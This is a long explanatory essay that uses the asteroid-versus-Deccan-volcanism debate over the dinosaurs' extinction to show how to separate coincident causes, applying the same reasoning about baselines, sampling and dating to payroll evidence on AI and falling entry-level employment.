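# Separating coincident causes: what the mass-extinction debates can teach about attributing harm to AI

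## The two extinctions and the fall in entry-level jobs

Causal attribution means deciding what caused a harm and how much of it belongs to each cause. It is hardest with coincident causes, which are two or more possible causes that overlap so closely in time that their order alone does not separate them. Geologists have argued over one such case for more than forty years. About 66 million years ago, at the end of the Cretaceous period, an asteroid hit what is now Mexico during enormous volcanic eruptions in what is now India, and most species on Earth died out. Economists have a much newer case in the job market, where young Americans in occupations that artificial intelligence (AI) could affect have lost ground since late 2022. In the same few years, interest rates rose, a pandemic hiring boom ended, remote work became common and a tax rule changed.

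The comparison between these cases is this reference's own. They pose a similar problem of inference, because each has several suspected causes and nobody can rerun events with one of them removed.

### Two mass extinctions

The end-Cretaceous extinction eliminated about 76% of species, according to *The Mesozoic terminated in boreal spring*, a study of fish that died on the day of the impact. Among them were the flying pterosaurs, most marine reptiles, the ammonites (coil-shelled relatives of squid) and every dinosaur except the birds. A thin layer of clay marks the event in rocks around the world. Geologists call this layer the Cretaceous–Paleogene, or K–Pg, boundary, after the periods on either side of it. Older papers call it the Cretaceous–Tertiary, or K/T, boundary.

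The asteroid was more than 10 kilometres across, and its crater, Chicxulub, lies under the Yucatán Peninsula. *On impact and volcanism across the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Hull, Bornemann et al., 2020) estimates that the collision produced more than 50,000 cubic kilometres of debris and released some 325 billion tonnes of sulfur from the target rock. Dust and sulfur particles block sunlight, so the impact is usually thought to have killed mainly through an "impact winter" of darkness and cold.

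The eruptions in India built the Deccan Traps, a flood basalt province, meaning a region where enormous volumes of lava erupted over a geologically short time. Hull and colleagues estimate that roughly 500,000 cubic kilometres of lava erupted over about 710,000 years, a period that includes the extinction. EARTH Magazine's *Impact or eruptions* gives a larger figure, possibly more than a million cubic kilometres, for the whole province, which formed over several million years. Lava kills only what lies in its path, so the danger to the rest of the planet came from gas. Sulfur dioxide cools the climate for centuries at most, and carbon dioxide warms it for much longer. Lava erupted both before and after the impact, and geologists still disagree about how much erupted before it.

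The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, is the most severe mass extinction known. It happened while another flood basalt province, the Siberian Traps, was forming, and those eruptions are the leading suspected cause. *The Anatomy and Lethality of the Siberian Traps Large Igneous Province* (2025), a review article, credits greenhouse gases from the Siberian magma with a major role in the climate changes that set off the extinction, but it also calls the nature of the causal links "enigmatic". Geologists have not fully worked out how the eruptions killed, even though no other suspected cause is a serious rival.

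The Siberian eruptions may have been so much deadlier than the Deccan ones partly because of the rock around them. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* (2026), a geology blog post, explains that the Siberian magma spread through thick beds of limestone, shale and sulfur-bearing salts and baked extra gas out of them. The most voluminous Deccan eruptions came up through granite, which could release little gas.

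The end-Permian extinction matters to the argument about the end-Cretaceous as a precedent. Kunio Kaiho, a geologist at Tohoku University, told Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, in 2020 that all five major mass extinctions coincided with large eruptions. Researchers want to know whether volcanism caused all five or all but the end-Cretaceous.

### Forty years of argument

Before 1980, the proposed causes of the end-Cretaceous extinction ranged from a nearby supernova to a flood of fresh water from an Arctic lake. In *Extraterrestrial Cause for Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) noted that two recent meetings on the subject had ended with no sign of consensus, and that nearly all the available information was about fossils. They contributed physical evidence, which they found while studying a different question. Luis Alvarez, a physicist,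 his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues Frank Asaro and Helen Michel wanted to know how long the boundary clay near Gubbio, in Italy, had taken to form. They planned to estimate this from the clay's iridium, a metal that is scarce in the Earth's crust and settles on the sea floor in meteorite dust. The clay held about 30 times the background amount, and boundary samples from Denmark and New Zealand had increases of about 160 and 20 times. The group inferred that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth, and that dust from the impact had stayed in the stratosphere for several years and darkened the sky enough to suppress photosynthesis.

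They did not have a crater. Glen Penfield and Antonio Camargo had already suspected a buried impact basin in Yucatán because of odd magnetic and gravity readings, but few people had noticed. Texas Monthly's *Cretaceous Crash* recounts how Carlos Byars, a Houston science journalist who knew of Penfield's find, mentioned it to Alan Hildebrand, whose team in Arizona was looking for the crater. They tracked down an overlooked drill core and found quartz with impact damage in it. *Chicxulub crater* (Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues, 1991) then proposed that a buried circular structure 180 kilometres wide was the crater. *New links between the Chicxulub impact structure and the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary* (1992) added evidence from core samples that this one structure could account for the impact debris at the boundary worldwide.

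The case for volcanism is older than the case for the asteroid. *Hyperthermal-driven mass extinctions* traces it to a suggestion by Vogt that the Deccan eruptions had poisoned life with trace metals. Through the 1980s and 1990s, Rampino and Stothers, and separately Courtillot, documented that flood basalt eruptions and mass extinctions coincide in time. Hull and colleagues, who favour the impact, explain why this work continued after the crater was discovered. No single way of killing seems to explain the losses both at sea and on land. Other asteroids and comets have hit the Earth, though probably none as large in the past 500 million years, and no other mass extinction has been unambiguously linked to one. Flood basalts are strongly suspected of causing the extinctions at the end of the Permian and the Triassic.

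Researchers dispute how far that last argument applies. Green, Renne and Keller (2023), in *Reply to Henehan and Witts*, argue that flood basalts kept driving extinctions in the more recent past, because the two coincide more often than they would by chance. Henehan and Witts (2023), in *Continental flood basalts do not drive later Phanerozoic extinctions*, accept the volcanic link for the earlier extinctions but reject it for the end-Cretaceous, because by then shell-building plankton had changed how the ocean responds to carbon dioxide. The debate has been heated throughout. Quanta Magazine's *A Rapid End Strikes the Dinosaur Extinction Debate* (2020) reports that The Atlantic called it "The Nastiest Feud in Science".

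Three positions remain.

The palaeontologist Alfio Alessandro Chiarenza attributes the extinction of the non-avian dinosaurs to the impact rather than the eruptions. Chiarenza's team used a climate model to simulate the two events, separately and together, and estimated how much dinosaur habitat each would have left. In the simulations, a severe impact winter left none, while the eruptions left the equatorial regions habitable. The team's paper, *Asteroid impact, not volcanism, caused the end-Cretaceous dinosaur extinction* (2020), calls the impact "the main driver" of the dinosaurs' extinction. A large review, reported in Scientific American's *A Theory Set in Stone*, also supports the wider claim about all life, finding that a single impact near Yucatán best explains the whole mass extinction.

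Vivek Kale and colleagues hold that volcanism was the main cause, and the title of their 2025 paper states that "Deccan volcanism caused Terminal Cretaceous Mass Extinction". They re-estimated the volume of lava from more than 80 sections across the province and concluded that around 70% of it erupted in the 300,000 years before the extinction. They argue that the gases warmed the climate and destabilised life, and that the asteroid then destroyed ecosystems that were already failing. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction*, which summarises the paper, also makes the most damaging objection to it, which is that Kale and colleagues do not analyse the organisms of the period, and that the studies from which they took their temperature curves found that the warming had only a limited effect on marine life.

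Petersen, Dutton and Lohmann (2016) argue in *End-Cretaceous extinction in Antarctica linked to both Deccan volcanism and meteorite impact* that both causes contributed to the extinction. They measured past sea temperatures from fossil shells on Seymour Island, off the Antarctic Peninsula, and found two episodes of warming that matched two pulses of extinction. Ten species disappeared around the start of the main Deccan eruptions and fourteen at the time of the impact. They call the sequence a "one-two punch", in which volcanic warming may have left the ecosystem more vulnerable to the impact. Their evidence covers only 24 species at one site, so it cannot support a global conclusion by itself.

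Kale and Petersen are closer on the order of events than their labels suggest. Both groups describe life under volcanic stress, followed by an asteroid impact. Much of their disagreement is over which of the two should be called the "cause".

### The fall in entry-level jobs

The present-day case comes mainly from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at US firms that use the payroll company ADP. They rank occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or is used for. Since November 2022, employment of workers aged 22–25 has fallen in the more exposed occupations and grown in the less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The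 change has come mostly from firms hiring fewer beginners rather than from workers leaving or being laid off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and say they have not estimated the effect of AI. Not every measure shows harm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

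AI is one of several possible causes of the fall in entry-level jobs. The table draws on Brynjolfsson and colleagues and on *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

| Date | Possible cause | How it could reduce entry-level hiring |
|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | Remote work | People learn a job more slowly at a distance, so beginners are worth less to an employer |
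| 2022 | Change to Section 174 of the US tax code | Firms could no longer deduct research costs, including software development, at once |
| From March 2022 | Interest-rate rises by the Federal Reserve | Borrowing costs more, and firms expand less |
| 2022–2023 | Unwinding of pandemic hiring | Firms that had hired too many people, above all in technology, cut back |
| November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | AI can do much of the routine research, analysis and writing that junior staff used to do |

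Brynjolfsson and colleagues add another possible cause, the pandemic's damage to young people's education. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the models of that year were weak and few firms used them, so AI as a cause of job losses would have grown over years. In that respect it is more like the Deccan eruptions than the asteroid.

### Confounders, counterfactuals and three questions

Suppose a gardener sprays a new weedkiller around her tomatoes, a frost comes the same night, and by the weekend half the plants are dead. The weedkiller and the frost are coincident causes. She wants to know what would have happened to the plants that week if the frost had come but she hadn't sprayed. This is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if one cause had been absent and everything else had been the same.

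She cannot observe that week, so she asks the neighbours and finds that gardens with weedkiller lost more tomatoes than gardens without it. But people spray in the damp gardens at the bottom of the hill, because weeds grow thickest there, and cold air collects there too. Frost is therefore a confounder in her survey. It affects the harm and varies with the suspected cause, so she can mistake its effect for the weedkiller's.

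Remote work could do the same in the jobs case. Occupations that people can do from home tend to have high AI exposure, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only two of them in the least-exposed fifth of occupations. Interest rates are a coincident cause because they began to rise months before ChatGPT appeared, but the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. By this measure of sensitivity, the rate rises should have hurt the comparison group more, so they would be more likely to hide an effect of AI than to imitate one. But the measure uses pre-2020 data and leans towards goods-producing industries, so it may misjudge how the 2022 rises affected office work.

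Neither geologists nor economists can observe the counterfactual they need. The asteroid struck partway through the Deccan eruptions, so nobody can see how the eruptions would have ended without it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) similarly point out in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that no experiment compares a world with AI to a world without it.

Someone who asks whether the weedkiller "caused" the loss may be asking any of three questions, and arguments about attribution often run them together.

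**Was the cause present?** Residue on the leaves would show only that weedkiller reached the tomatoes. Hull and colleagues regard it as beyond reasonable doubt that both the impact and the volcanism occurred within several hundred thousand years of the end-Cretaceous extinction. The jobs case is less clear, because AI exposure describes the tasks in an occupation, not whether a given employer has adopted AI. SIEPR cites a Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of firms use AI and a household survey in which over 40% of employed people use it at work.

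A suspected cause can be present without making any difference to the harm. If a frost was hard enough to kill every plant, the weedkiller made no difference. A suspected cause may even have reduced the harm. Chiarenza's team concluded that carbon dioxide from the Deccan eruptions may have warmed the planet enough to soften the impact winter, in which case the eruptions, though enormous, slightly helped the dinosaurs.

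**What share of the harm is due to each cause?** Some tomatoes may have died in the frost only because weedkiller had already weakened them, and it is not obvious which cause to attribute those deaths to. Petersen and colleagues face the same problem with their second pulse of extinction. A new phase of Deccan volcanism began at about the time of the impact, and they say they cannot separate the two.

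It is easy to shift between these questions when making claims about cause. Chiarenza's team allows for lesser causes in its paper by calling the impact the "main driver". But in *Asteroid impact, not volcanic activity, killed the dinosaurs, study finds*, a news report on the same work, a team member rules them out by calling the impact winter "the only plausible explanation". SIEPR is more careful about jobs, saying that the hard market for new graduates "may be partly due to AI". This tentatively suggests that AI made a difference, without estimating its share of the effect.

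## Measuring the loss and choosing a baseline

Before anyone can answer these three questions, somebody has to measure the harm, and an error there can make the attribution wrong. A loss is the gap between what people observe and a baseline, the level they would have expected without the harm. The observations can mislead because palaeontologists observe only the animals that fossilised and were later dug up, and economists observe only the workers who appear in their records. The baseline can also mislead, because it is a judgement about what was normal or what would have happened next.

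### How a sudden extinction can look gradual

Species should disappear together at the K–Pg boundary if the asteroid caused most of the extinctions, but many should disappear earlier, one after another, if the Deccan eruptions did. It seems a collector could tell which was the main cause by noting the highest rock layer in which each species is found.

In 1982 Philip Signor and Jere Lipps explained why this doesn't work. The youngest known fossil of a species almost never comes from its last days, and the gap tends to be larger for rarer species. Species that died out on the same day therefore seem to disappear from the record one by one. Geologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect. Ted Nield, in *Last words on the cross*, compares it to shopping. Nield will probably buy more bleach before dying, but may already have bought the last hand degreaser. Anyone with only the receipts would date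 the degreaser's end years too early.

Suppose a species lived right up to the impact, and collectors find it in 10% of one-metre intervals of rock. The chance of missing it in any one metre is 0.9, so the chance of missing it in all of the top ten metres is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If they do miss it there, its last known fossil will lie at least 10 metres below the impact layer.

How many years that represents depends on how fast the sediment built up. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study indicates that dinosaurs were not in decline before the meteorite* (2025), the geologist Thierry Adatte says that dinosaur bones at one site in New Mexico lie about 20 metres below the boundary and are about 340,000 years older than it. If the sediment there built up steadily, it did so at about 6 centimetres per thousand years, so 10 metres took about 170,000 years.

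The table shows how many of 20 such species, all alive until the day of the impact, would on average have at least one fossil between each level and the boundary.

| Distance below the boundary | Time before the impact | Species still to be found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 340,000 years | 18 |
| 10 metres | 170,000 years | 13 |
| 5 metres | 85,000 years | 8 |
| 1 metre | 17,000 years | 2 |

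None of these species was declining, yet the count falls from 18 to 2. This false decline also roughly coincides with the main Deccan eruptions, which according to Adatte began about 300,000 years before the boundary. A collector who took the count at face value would have wrongly attributed extinctions to the eruptions.

Species as rare as these are little help in separating the two causes. A collector would need 29 empty metres in a row to rule out bad luck at the usual 5% level, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. At the New Mexico rate, that is nearly 500,000 years of sediment. The calculation also assumes that every metre is equally likely to hold a fossil, which isn't true of real rocks.

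The effect doesn't show that the extinction was sudden, either. A gradual extinction would leave a similar record, so we can't tell from the last appearances of rare species which one happened. In *K/T, Sig-Lipps (or is it Signor-Lip?)*, a contributor to the PaleoNet mailing list calls this one of the most important conclusions of the 1982 paper and says people rarely state it.

Common fossils are less likely to give a false impression of early decline. If a species turns up in 90% of one-metre intervals, the chance of missing it in both of the top two metres is 1%. Microscopic plankton can be this common, and they show little sign of an early decline. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* reports no rise in extinction among several groups of plankton, or among ammonites, bivalves and snails, in the last few hundred thousand years of the Cretaceous.

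### Were the dinosaurs already in decline?

Dinosaur fossils are rare, and palaeontologists have argued since the late 1800s about whether dinosaurs were declining before they went extinct. If they had been losing species for millions of years, the asteroid did not cause all of their decline from their peak, and it may have hit animals that were already vulnerable.

Collectors have found more than 8,000 dinosaur fossils in North America from the last 18 million years of the Cretaceous. Taken at face value, these suggest that the number of species peaked about 75 million years ago and then fell for nine million years. Astrobiology's *Dinosaurs apparent decline prior to asteroid may be due to a poor fossil record* (2025) describes how Chris Dean of University College London and colleagues tested whether the fall was real.

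Dean's team used occupancy modelling, which separates how widely a group lived from how likely a search is to find it. The method needs repeated searches of the same area. If a group turns up in three of ten collections from one area, the animals were there, so the seven misses show how often searches fail to find them. According to Discover's *New Evidence Debunks the Theory That Dinosaurs Were Declining Before the Asteroid*, the team found that the land occupied by four dinosaur groups stayed stable while the chance of finding their fossils fell. That chance fell mainly because fewer places have exposed, accessible rock from the very end of the period.

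This undermines the simple count, but it doesn't prove that the number of species didn't fall, because a group can occupy the same land with fewer species. The study also covers only North America, which supplies about half of the world's dinosaur record, and Cosmos notes that researchers can't yet repeat the method elsewhere. Dean told CNN's Katie Hunt that the study would not be "the last word".

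Andrew Flynn of New Mexico State University and colleagues addressed the question by dating one set of rocks more precisely. The rocks, a New Mexico formation called the Naashoibito Member, lack the boundary clay that would normally fix their age. Earlier researchers had compared the formation's species with those found elsewhere and estimated that it was about 70 million years old, although other estimates were younger. Science News' *Dinosaurs were thriving before the asteroid hit, new analysis suggests* describes how Flynn's team combined two methods. Magnetic minerals showed that the Earth's magnetic field was reversed when the rocks formed, which narrowed their age to a few possible periods. Argon dating then showed that the youngest crystal was 66.38 million years old. Sediment can't be older than the youngest crystal in it, so the rocks must date from the last 380,000 years or so of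 the Cretaceous, a figure Flynn gives in the University of Edinburgh's *Research uncovers last surviving dinosaurs in New Mexico*.

The new date changes the count of late dinosaur species. Palaeontologists knew the last North American dinosaurs mainly from the Hell Creek rocks of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas, and some suspected that a few similar species had covered the whole continent. The New Mexico community included crested duck-billed dinosaurs and the long-necked *Alamosaurus*, its main plant-eater, while Hell Creek had neither. If the two communities lived at the same time, the continent's last dinosaurs were more varied than Hell Creek alone suggests.

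Flynn told Science News, of the dinosaurs, that "without this impact, they weren't on their way out". The New Mexico fossils can't fully support that counterfactual. Adatte objects that they date from about 340,000 years before the impact, which by Adatte's own dating is before the main eruptions began. A community that was flourishing then could still have declined once the eruptions were under way. Hell Creek provides better evidence of how dinosaurs fared during the eruptions. *Deccan Volcanism And Mass Extinction* reports dinosaur fossils there within a few tens of centimetres of the boundary, in numbers comparable to those lower down. These fossils date from at most a few thousand years before the boundary.

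Other researchers still find a decline, partly because they measure something else. Manabu Sakamoto and colleagues argued in 2016 that dinosaurs had been losing species faster than they gained them for tens of millions of years. Condamine and colleagues, whose 2021 paper Adatte considers the best on the subject, found a similar imbalance in six dinosaur families from about 76 million years ago. Calculations like these can depend heavily on their assumptions. *Mechanistic phylodynamic models do not provide conclusive evidence that non-avian dinosaurs were in decline before their final extinction* (2024) fitted two models to dinosaur family trees. Whether a decline appeared depended on which tree was used and probably on how each model treated missing fossils.

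The evidence as a whole makes a decline in North American dinosaurs just before the impact look unlikely. It is much less informative about the rest of the world. Cosmos mentions a 2022 study of Chinese eggshells that suggested a decline over the two million years before the impact. Lindsay Zanno (2025), in *Dinosaur diversity before the asteroid*, still regards the dinosaurs' vulnerability at the time of the impact as an open question.

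### The 19% shortfall in entry-level jobs

Payroll records are far more complete than fossils, but the size of the loss still depends on the baseline. ADP runs payrolls for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only full-time employees at firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into fifths by AI exposure and count the employees in each.

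Their headline figure compares workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at the start, there were about 89 at the end. If employment in those occupations had grown as fast as in the less exposed group, there would have been about 110. The shortfall is 21 workers out of 110, or about 19%.

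The same records produce very different figures depending on what is measured. The 19% doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, or even that exposed occupations have 19% fewer young workers than before.

| Group and comparison | Change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed occupations, against the pace of less exposed ones | −19% |
| Young workers in exposed occupations, against their own starting number | −11% |
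| All workers aged 22–25 in the sample | −2% |
| All workers in the sample | +6% |

The third row follows from the first two. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 young workers were in exposed occupations and 43 were in other occupations. Those numbers changed to about 51 and 47, for a total of about 98. The fourth row shows that total employment grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, which is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no evidence of economy-wide job losses from AI.

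The 19% figure also relies on the less exposed group to show what would have happened without the harm. If AI changed that group too, the baseline is wrong. Suppose a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a warehouse job instead. The exposed group loses one worker and the less exposed group gains one, so the gap between them widens by more than the one programming job that disappeared.

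### Starting from the peak of a boom

The gap between the two groups was already widening and narrowing before November 2022, a natural starting point for a study of AI because ChatGPT came out that month. Economists use the term "pre-trend" for a difference between compared groups that was already growing or shrinking before the suspected cause began.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the loss in firms with records going back to 2018, comparing young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth. The most exposed group's relative position rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a pandemic peak around mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which erased the pandemic gain and left the group about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

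Measuring from the peak therefore gives a fall of 30 points, but AI can't have caused all of it, because the exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their old position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Similarly, measuring the dinosaurs' loss from their apparent peak 75 million years ago would wrongly attribute nine million years of supposed decline to the asteroid.

The remaining 17 points are harder to attribute to the end of the boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the exposed occupations had only been coming down from a boom, the fall should have stopped when they reached their old level, yet it continued for more than three years. This suggests that the end of the boom isn't the full explanation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rest. The researchers also name remote work and disrupted schooling as plausible contributors, and the gap roughly halves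 when they control for education.

### A national survey finds a smaller gap

The American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey, provides a check on the payroll data up to 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for workers aged 22–25 over 2022–2024, again using the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. In the payroll data, employment growth was about 13 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed (−0.132). In the survey, it was about 2 points lower (−0.022, with a margin of error from −0.055 to +0.011). The survey result is compatible with no gap, and its range excludes the payroll figure.

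Differences in the kinds of worker each source covers don't explain this. When the researchers limited the survey to full-time civilian employees, to match the payroll data, the gap barely changed, at −0.019. Industry matters more. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at −0.231 in the payroll data and −0.213 in the survey. In education, health and public administration the estimates have opposite signs, at −0.074 and +0.245. The payroll sample also has a larger share of its young workers in the first group of industries than the survey does (34% against 22%) and a smaller share in the second (16% against 24%).

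Part of the disagreement may come from the survey. The Census Bureau revised the population estimates it uses to weight the 2024 responses, and an unweighted count of the respondents gives a gap of −0.047, which is still much smaller than the payroll figure. The survey also stops in 2024, and the payroll gap has since widened to about −0.205.

The evidence for a gap is therefore good in white-collar industries but weak for the country as a whole. Multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed occupations would not give a valid estimate of national job loss.

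### Checks to make before looking for a cause

The first step is to choose the unit of harm. Palaeontologists disagree about whether the horned dinosaur *Torosaurus* was a separate kind of animal or a fully grown *Triceratops*. Air & Space's *New Wrinkle to the Story of the Last Dinosaurs* points out that the second view halves the number of kinds of large horned dinosaur in western North America at the end of the Cretaceous, although the number of animals stays the same. For jobs, the unit could be employment, hiring, unemployment or pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, so a study of pay alone could have missed the divergence in employment.

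Choosing the population requires the same care. Hell Creek's dinosaurs show no decline before the boundary, but its mammals show changes about 650,000 and 200,000 years before it, including a fall in the numbers of marsupials and their relatives. A researcher could therefore strengthen the case against the volcanoes by studying only the mammals, or weaken it by studying only the dinosaurs. It is safer to choose the population before seeing which one suffered most, and to report the others alongside it.

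An easy way to check how much a loss depends on the start date is to move the date. If the loss shrinks by half when the count begins two years earlier, the reader should know. The method of measurement also has to stay the same from one date to the next. By the payroll study's current method, the shortfall rose four points, from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% in the latest. Comparing the 19% with the study's first headline figure of 13% would suggest a rise of six points in less than a year, but that figure and the 16% that followed it came from a more complex method, a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

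It also helps to try a baseline that is unfavourable to the suspected cause. The exposed occupations lost about 13 points of relative position between mid-2020 and November 2022, a period of about 29 months. Had they gone on falling at that rate for the next 43 months, they would have lost about 19 more, which is slightly more than they did lose. On this baseline nothing is left for AI to explain. I wouldn't

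 rely on it, because a boom that is unwinding has no obvious reason to carry on past the level where it began. It would be reasonable only if something other than the end of the boom, such as remote work, was already pulling these occupations down.

Finally, the sample itself may create the pattern. Dean's team found this with the missing rock, and payroll data have gaps too. The main payroll sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, and its total employment grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%, while official figures for the whole country show growth of 3.1%. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers appears in both versions of the sample, which is reassuring. However, very few of the firms have fewer than ten employees, so if young people are finding exposed jobs at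 small start-ups instead, the sample would show jobs as lost that had only moved.

The measured loss also depends on how the researchers handle missing job titles. About 30% of the payroll records lack a title, and the researchers fill in many of these from the same worker's other records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations is down 12% since November 2022 when the filled-in titles are included, and 8% when they are not.

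## Dating the causes and the loss on one timescale

A cause can't begin after its effect, so dating a harm and its suspected causes precisely enough can rule out the causes that began too late. The Deccan eruptions are hard to test this way because they happened so long ago. A 1% error in a date of 66 million years is 660,000 years, nearly as long as the main phase of the eruptions. Economists studying the fall in entry-level jobs know to the day when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but they disagree by years about when the fall began.

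### Two radioactive clocks

Geologists date the eruptions with two methods based on radioactive decay. Uranium–lead dating uses zircon, a mineral that takes in uranium but almost no lead as it crystallises. Uranium-238 decays to lead-206 at a known rate, so the ratio of the two gives the crystal's age:

age = (1/λ) × ln(1 + lead-206/uranium-238)

Here λ is the decay constant, the fraction of uranium-238 that decays each year (about 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁰). A crystal with one atom of lead-206 for every 97 of uranium-238 is about 66 million years old.

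Basalt, the rock of the Deccan Traps, rarely contains zircon. Schoene, Eddy and colleagues (2019), in *U-Pb constraints on pulsed eruption of the Deccan Traps*, therefore looked for it mainly in the reddish layers of soil and ash between the lava flows. Of 141 samples, 24 held enough zircon to date. If the crystals fell as fresh volcanic ash, their date lies between the dates of the flows below and above, but if wind or water carried them in from older rock, the layer is younger than its zircons.

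Argon–argon dating dates the lava itself. Potassium-40 decays to argon-40, a gas that escapes from molten rock but builds up once the rock cools. Researchers put the sample in a nuclear reactor, where neutrons turn some of its potassium-39 into argon-39. They can then measure two kinds of argon in the same gas instead of argon and potassium separately. They irradiate a mineral of known age, called a standard, beside the sample to find out how many neutrons the sample received.

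*The eruptive tempo of Deccan volcanism in relation to the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* (Sprain, Renne and colleagues, 2019) reports 19 new argon dates from plagioclase, a common mineral in basalt. Plagioclase is hard to date precisely because it contains little potassium. The team heated each sample in steps and measured the gas released at each step. The error for a single step averaged 3.2 million years, so the precision of the final dates comes from averaging many measurements.

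Averaging reduces random error but not an error that all the measurements share. In uranium–lead dating, such errors come from the decay constant and from the tracer, a solution of known composition that the laboratory adds to each dissolved crystal. *Timing of global regression and microbial bloom linked with the Permian-Triassic boundary mass extinction*, a study of ash beds from the time of the end-Permian extinction, gives three error figures for its dates. The first covers the measurement alone, the second adds the tracer, and the third also adds the decay constant.

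In argon–argon dating, the largest shared error usually comes from the age assumed for the standard. Most laboratories use crystals from the Fish Canyon Tuff, a volcanic rock in Colorado. Some assume that the crystals are 28.201 million years old and others 28.294 million. That difference of a third of 1% shifts a date of 66 million years by about 220,000 years.

Sprain's team uses an argon date of 66.052 million years for the K–Pg boundary, and Schoene's team uses a uranium–lead date of 66.016 million. The two dates are only 36,000 years apart, but the argon date depends on the older age for the standard. With the younger age, it would fall to about 65.84 million years, and the gap would grow to about 180,000 years. Someone who took the impact's date from argon and the eruptions' dates from uranium could then mistakenly place the impact in the middle of an eruption that actually began 100,000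 years later.

The safest remedy is to date both events by the same method, with the same standard or tracer. Any shared error then shifts both dates in the same direction and leaves the gap between them almost unchanged.

### Which of two events came first

To test whether two dates are far enough apart to establish an order, divide the gap between them by the square root of the summed squared uncertainties:

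ratio = gap / √(error₁² + error₂²)

The rule squares the errors before adding them because two independent errors are rarely both at their largest in opposite directions. It also assumes that both errors are quoted at the same confidence level. Many geologists quote two standard deviations (2σ), a range that should contain the true date about 95% of the time, and a ratio above 1 then makes the order reasonably secure. Others quote one standard deviation (1σ), which covers about 68%, so the ratio has to reach about 2.

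Westerhold, Dallanave and colleagues (2025), in *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases and global climate change*, cite a uranium–lead date of 66.358 ± 0.060 million years for an early phase of the eruptions on the Malwa Plateau, in the north of the Deccan province. The uranium–lead date for the K–Pg boundary is 66.016 ± 0.050 million years (both errors are 2σ). The gap is 342,000 years, which is 4.4 times the combined error of 78,000 years (√(60² + 50²), in thousands), so this lava clearly erupted before the impact.

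The order is much less clear higher in the lava pile. In the Western Ghats mountains, where geologists have studied the Deccan lavas most closely, the character of the lava changes between the Bushe and Poladpur formations. Sprain's team dates this change to 66.03 ± 0.04 million years and the K–Pg boundary to 66.052 ± 0.008 million, both at 1σ. The gap is 22 thousand years and the combined error is 41 thousand, a ratio of 0.5. On these figures, there is about a 70% chance that the change came after the impact.

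Sprain and colleagues give the likely range as 60,000 years before the boundary to 20,000 years after it. They appear to have swapped the two figures, because their own dates give a range of about 20,000 years before to 60,000 years after, and they place the boundary some 25 metres below the change.

A low ratio doesn't show that two events happened together, because with errors this large, events 50,000 years apart could easily look simultaneous. An ecosystem can collapse or recover well within that time.

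The asteroid impact can be placed relative to the extinctions without either clock, because its debris forms the K–Pg boundary layer. A palaeontologist can see in a single cliff which fossils stop at that layer. Nobody has found the layer in the Western Ghats. As Courtney Sprain says in Science News' *Dueling dates for a huge eruption reignite the debate over dinosaurs' death*, "The only way to identify the KPg is to date it."

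### How much Deccan lava came before the impact

Schoene's and Sprain's teams agree that the main phase of the eruptions began well before the impact and lasted 700,000 to 800,000 years. An earlier paper by Schoene, Samperton and colleagues (2015) put its start about 250,000 years before the boundary. The two teams disagree about how much lava had erupted before the asteroid hit.

| Study | Main dating method | Lava before the K–Pg boundary |
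|---|---|---|
| Schoene and colleagues (2019) | Uranium–lead, on zircon | A first pulse at 66.3–66.15 million years ago and a second from about 66.1 million |
| Sprain and colleagues (2019) | Argon–argon, on lava | About 25% of the total |
| Westerhold and colleagues (2025) | Orbital cycles in sea-floor sediment | Major phases at 66.49 and 66.28 million years ago |
| Kale and colleagues (2025) | Fossils, magnetic reversals and lava chemistry | About 70% of the total, in the last 300,000 years |

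The first two results looked incompatible when they appeared in the same issue of *Science*. Schoene's team found four pulses, each lasting up to 100,000 years, with quieter periods between them. They calculated a 90% probability that the second pulse, which produced the Poladpur lavas, began tens of thousands of years before the extinction. Sprain's team found nearly continuous eruptions, and one of its charts seemed to show a surge at the time of the impact.

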